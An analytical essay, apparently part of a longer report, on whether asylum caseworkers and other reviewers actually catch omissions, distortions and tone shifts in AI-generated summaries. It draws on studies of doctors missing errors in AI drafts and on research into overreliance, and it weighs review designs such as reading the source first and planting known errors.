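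People seldom check the references in AI answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Students used references most on ChatGPT, where they pointed to about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was still high. The questions were general, such as why leaves change color, and a caseworker has much better reasons to check. But citations can reassure people who don't read them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

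### Searching the file with a checklist

To find a fact missing from a summary, a reviewer needs a tool that starts from the documents and works at a finer scale than topics. Dou and colleagues built a tool for grading summaries that could also do this. A model receives a list of items to find, then searches the file and opens documents much as a person would. For each item, it records what it found, the exact words, and their location. The tool used at least 36% less text than methods that read everything, and its results were competitive.

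An asylum office could write such a list for its own files. One item might be every date the applicant has given for each event, with any reason for a change. If the tool worked, it would return "May" from the earlier form, "June" from the interview, and the remark about the calendar, each with its source. The screen could then show the caseworker which of these the summary left out. Dou and colleagues have tested the tool only on lawsuits and medical literature reviews, so its accuracy on asylum files is unknown.

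Checking against a list would also find only what someone had thought to include. In the lawsuits that Dou and colleagues studied, 78% of the summaries by legal experts included facts outside the list, about seven per summary. A list that covered dates and injuries would miss the employer's line about the men who came to the shop, unless it also covered whether anyone had looked for the applicant since.

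## Whether reviewers look at the source on their screen

A side-by-side display or a link makes the source easy to open, but the reviewer still has to read it. Whether a caseworker checks the word "beaten" in a summary against the transcript depends largely on how busy she is and how much she trusts the tool.

### Doctors who missed errors in AI drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington took part in the simulation. Each doctor received 18 messages, each with a draft reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it.

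Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes serious errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, a doctor missed the error in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. An organization that took edits as proof of careful review would have counted the second group as careful.

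The doctors could see the patient's message as well as the draft, much like a caseworker with a transcript beside a summary. They could not have caught the outdated vaccine advice by reading the message, but in the child's case the message described textbook signs of the emergency. Only five doctors noticed that the draft had missed the emergency. Of the four errors, this is the closest to an omission in a summary, because the draft was a plausible reply about stomach viruses that left out the most important point.

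The results show what the doctors sent but not whether they read the patient's message. Some may have skipped it, while others may have read it and accepted the AI's interpretation. A screen that made doctors open the message would help only those who had skipped it. Because all the doctors worked with AI drafts, the experiment also can't show how many would have missed the same signs without them.

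Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less watchful. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, or 22%, which is coincidentally the share of live ACS summaries that failed their first check. If people become less watchful as errors become rarer, they will catch a smaller share of a better tool's errors, but the better tool could still be safer. For example, if the error rate fell from 22% to 5% and reviewers caught a tenth of the errors instead of a third, the share of drafts with an uncaught error would still fall from about 15% to 4.5%.

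Doctors in real clinics seem to accept drafts blindly less often than doctors did in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Many felt that the tools reduced their burden, although the measured time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. These findings do not show that clinicians catch the dangerous errors, since many of Biro's doctors also edited faulty drafts without fixing them.

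Human review can catch some kinds of error very well. *For the record*, a review paper on voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces a wrong word that looks odd in its sentence, which probably makes its mistakes easier to spot. A fluent summary has fewer such clues, and the paper warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to find. It also reports one of the few measured times for this kind of work, an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft clinical note in simulation.

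### When the facts are right and the tone has changed

A summary may also give the wrong overall impression even though each sentence is accurate, which leaves the reviewer no particular sentence to doubt. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that language models changed the sentiment of the source text in 26.42% of cases. They then tested whether such changes affect readers' decisions.

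UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the experiment, in which 70 people read either original customer reviews or AI summaries of them, for products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers report this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 62%.

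The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, for example from negative to positive, and such changes are rare. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports how often each kind of change occurred with four models. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of the product review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less likely to buy. The experiment therefore shows how much an extreme change can affect readers, but not how much a typical summary does.

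It also had no group that saw the summary and the original together, so it can't show whether having the source on screen would have corrected the impression. An example from the earlier paper suggests that links to the source would not correct it. A customer praised a tablet's wallpaper, apps and speed, and complained about its storage, battery and speakers before deciding to return it. GPT-3.5's summary covered the praise in half a sentence and devoted the rest to the complaints and the return. The review supports every statement in the summary, so a reader who followed a link from each one would find it confirmed.

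Alessa and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label the tone of each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, then counted the pairs with different labels. GPT-4o-mini labeled the tablet review neutral and its summary negative. But someone could reasonably call a review negative if the customer returns the product, and in that case the summary didn't change the tone. Some of the 26% may therefore reflect borderline labels.

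An asylum summary could do something similar by collecting an applicant's hesitations. If he said "I don't remember" five times in a four-hour interview, a summary that mentioned all five in one paragraph would make him sound evasive. The caseworker would find all five in the transcript, but would have to remember or reread the hours in which he answered readily to judge whether the paragraph was fair.

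Where a fact appears in the source can also affect a summary's tone. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the researchers attribute the effect on buyers partly to models' tendency to focus on the beginning of a text. A review that opens with praise and ends with complaints can therefore get a favorable summary. The same tendency could hurt an applicant whose file describes a mistake first and its correction later.

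Readers can't simply correct for a known slant, because its direction varies. Quan found in *Soft Deception by Design* that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for lower-rated hotels. In the earlier paper on product reviews, the models mostly toned down praise. Telling the model to keep the original tone didn't help much. When Alessa and colleagues told one version of Llama 3 not to alter sentiment, the share of news interviews whose tone changed fell only from 21.9% to 21.0%, and the share for product reviews rose slightly. Most of the models tested were small or old, so current ones may do better.

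### What a check costs the reviewer

People often accept wrong advice from AI even when it comes with an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is a choice, though not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In simplified form, a reviewer checks a statement if:

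> chance it is wrong × chance that checking reveals this × value of catching the error > cost of checking

The researchers tested the idea with mazes. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and a simulated AI's suggestion, which was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the mistake. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

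In the first of five studies, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than following a line. It made no difference in small and medium mazes, though the researchers had expected it to help in medium ones. In later studies, routes that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned them more money.

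A long transcript resembles the maze in that finding a passage in 50 pages is slow, but reading it is quick once a link has highlighted it. If 1.47% of a summary's sentences are unsupported, the rate the doctors found in the Asgari study of medical notes, a caseworker would have to check 68 sentences, on average, to find one error. That would take 17 minutes if she can check each linked sentence in 15 seconds, but nearly three and a half hours if she has to search the transcript for three minutes each time.

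Even with links, a caseworker would confirm about 67 sentences for every one she corrected. Only 44% of the unsupported sentences in that study were major errors, so she would need nearly 40 minutes to find one that could affect a decision. She might sensibly conclude from her own experience that checking is rarely worth the time.

Her experience is also a poor guide to the value of checking. Checking takes her time, but the applicant suffers if she misses an error, and she may never learn that she missed it. Most caseworkers in the borders inspector's survey said senior managers put quantity first. If caseworkers weigh the effort of checking against its benefit to them, a link will do less good in an office that rewards speed than in one that gives them time to check and credit for the errors they find.

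The evidence comes from people who were paid $4 for about 20 minutes of maze puzzles and had already seen the AI make mistakes in training. Trained caseworkers have professional reasons to be careful, which these participants did not have. But caseworkers also work for months, so they have more time to get used to a tool that is usually right.

### Whether a passage can settle the question

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a different reason for the disappointing results. They argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They classify 29 results from earlier experiments with AI advice. The explanation allowed verification in five, and these were the only clear cases in which it helped people and AI together do better than either alone. The neatness of this pattern is a reason for caution, because Fok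 and Weld could see the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

In one of their examples, an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can confirm the answer at once. In another, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise. The reader still can't tell whether the AI is right, because the review might end by calling the film terrible.

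Checking the word "beaten" is like answering the question about Einstein, because one passage, the applicant's denial, settles it. Judging whether the summary is a fair account of the interview requires the whole text, as the question about the film did, because no single passage can show that nothing important is missing. Fok and Weld note a similar limit in the maze, where a route through a wall proves that the route is wrong but doesn't prove that the exit is wrong.

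The two accounts have a lot in common, and Fok and Weld count the maze experiment in favor of their own. But the accounts differ over what more time and better incentives could achieve. On the cost account, a caseworker with an extra half hour and a manager who cared about accuracy would check more and rely less on the summary. If Fok and Weld are right, she could spend the half hour opening links and still miss the explanation about May, because none of the links leads to it. To find it, she would have to read the transcript.

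Later results support parts of both accounts. In the Pennsylvania experiment on linked summaries, links helped most with hallucinated content, where readers could often find the error by checking the linked passage. Nguyen and colleagues' highlights made students faster but worse at rejecting wrong answers. That result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the effort account, which predicts that easier checking leads to better checking. It fits Fok and Weld's argument, since matching colors do not show that an answer is correct. The highlights may have made it easier for students to feel that they had checked.

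The idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain better explains why they leave useful references unopened. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study, who seldom clicked on references, had little to gain from checking because nothing depended on the answers. Caseworkers handling real files may behave differently, and the click records of a live tool could be used to measure how often they open links.

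### Four ways to make reviewers look

Reviewers can still ignore a better link. An office could instead change the order of work or require a check of the source, though most of the evidence for these measures concerns AI advice other than summaries. The times below are rough estimates for an asylum interview.

| Design | Where the evidence comes from | Extra time per file | Could it expose the missing explanation about May? |
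|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source first | Mainly other AI advice | None if caseworkers already read it in full | Yes, if she remembers the explanation |
| Record a view first | Other AI advice | A few minutes after the interview | Yes, if she wrote the explanation down |
| Open every cited passage | Other AI advice | 7 to 22 minutes | Only if it is close to a cited passage |
| Plant known errors | AI-drafted replies to patients | Almost none on most files | It would measure how often caseworkers notice such gaps |

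### Reading the source first

The reason to read the transcript before the summary is to avoid anchoring, in which early information pulls later judgments toward it. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which people who saw an AI's explanation before forming their own view became anchored to it. A summary could have the same effect. A caseworker who first reads "He was detained for three days in March and beaten" in the summary might take "They did not beat me then" in the transcript as a comment on one particular day. If she reads the transcript first, the word "beaten" in the summary should look wrong to her.

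Reading the source is not enough to catch every omission, though. In the small trial by Bedi and colleagues, which did use summaries, clinicians read both texts to look for omissions and found only about half of the labeled ones. A caseworker may also have forgotten a detail the summary omits by the time she reads the summary.

Putting the transcript first need not use up the time the summary was supposed to save if caseworkers already read all the evidence, as the Home Office says they do. It would change only the order of reading, and the summary could still save them from rereading the transcript later. If the new order wiped out most of the 23 minutes saved in the pilot, that would suggest caseworkers had saved the time by skipping pages. Some time could be lost even if they had read everything, because a summary can make a first reading quicker by telling the reader what to expect.

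Software could keep the summary locked until the caseworker had opened every page of the transcript, but she could still scroll to the end without reading. The lock would work best when she has enough time to read properly, which is also when she may need it least.

### Recording a view first

A cognitive forcing function is a device that makes people think before they accept an answer, such as a delay before the AI's explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, with a task based on photographs of food, in which these devices made people less likely to accept wrong advice but also less likely to accept correct advice, which offset the benefit. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so an office that chose the screen its caseworkers preferred might choose the wrong one.

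The trade-off may matter less for summaries. Someone who rejects good advice about a meal gives a wrong answer, but a caseworker who doubts a correct sentence in a summary can check it against the transcript. She loses time but need not make a worse decision.

A reviewer can't record a view of a case before she knows anything about it. But most asylum caseworkers say that in their units the same person often interviews the applicant and decides the claim. After the interview, that person could spend three minutes listing the points she expects to decide the claim. In the invented case, one line might be "First said May for the shooting, then June, confused about calendar." When the summary arrived without that explanation, she could compare it with her own list.

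This version is untested. It would not help a caseworker who took over someone else's file unless the list came with the file. Writing the list could also commit a caseworker to an early opinion, so she should record the facts she thinks matter rather than whether she believes the applicant.

Three minutes is a small part of the 23 saved, so the objection about time is weak here. It would be stronger if she had to write a full assessment before seeing the summary, since she would then have done most of the work without it.

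### Opening the cited passages

A screen could also prevent the caseworker from finishing until she had opened the passage behind every statement. For a summary of 29 sentences, the average in the Asgari study, this would take about 7 minutes at 15 seconds per passage. At 45 seconds, it would take nearly 22 minutes, almost all of the time saved. The time per passage depends mainly on how short and precise the highlighted passages are.

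A forced click shows only that a passage appeared on the screen. Reviewers who find that nearly every passage agrees with the summary may soon click through without reading, and a log would make their work look more careful than it was. Fok and Weld expect forcing to work better when the explanation is easy to verify, because the reviewer gets an answer with little effort. Forced clicks would therefore help somewhat with "beaten" but very little with a change in tone or an omission.

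It would make more sense to require the check only for facts the caseworker intends to rely on. When she writes in a refusal letter that the applicant gave inconsistent dates, the screen could show everything he said about the date, including the earlier form and any explanation. Fok and Weld discuss a similar approach to AI advice, in which the system presents evidence for and against several options and the person decides. A letter that depends on three disputed facts would need three checks instead of 29. The search might still miss a passage, and a fact that is missing from both the summary and the letter would not trigger a check.

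### Planting errors to see who notices

An office can't tell from any of these designs whether its reviewers catch mistakes. To find out, it could put known errors into some summaries and count how many the reviewers report. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, such a count showed that doctors had missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, which was hardly evident from their own ratings of the drafts.

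The most useful test for asylum summaries would be to remove a line from an accurate summary, such as the explanation about May, and give it to a caseworker with the transcript available. Other summaries could include a word that contradicts the transcript, such as "beaten". The office would then know how often caseworkers catch omissions and, separately, how often they catch distortions.

The test needs enough cases. If one caseworker catches two of four planted errors, her true detection rate could be from about 7% to 93%. If a unit catches 50 of 100, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The office can therefore learn something about a unit or a screen, but it should not discipline someone over a few misses. In a related argument, Fok and Weld favor judging whether a person's strategy for relying on AI is sensible, rather than how a single case turns out.

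Closed cases are the safest way to run the test, because an error planted in a live case could influence a real decision. At 49 minutes per transcript, the average with a summary in the ACS pilot, 100 reviews would take about 82 hours. That is a lot of time, but it would be spread across a unit, and ordinary files would take no longer than before. Caseworkers who know a case is closed may be more careful than usual, so the result would probably overstate how careful they normally are. An office could instead plant errors in live files and reveal them before the caseworker decides. This would be more realistic, but failing to remove even one error could harm an applicant.

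Planting errors might also make people check more. If people check only when it seems worth the effort, a caseworker who expects errors and gets credit for finding them has more reason to look. The experiment by Biro and colleagues does not test this, because it measured the doctors' error detection only once. More suspicious caseworkers would also spend more time searching accurate summaries for errors.

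If the results were as poor as the doctors', the office would have to reconsider how much protection its reviewers provide. Suppose 15% of summaries were faulty, roughly the rate for live ACS summaries after second review, and caseworkers caught a third of them. One summary in ten would then still be faulty when the caseworker made her decision.
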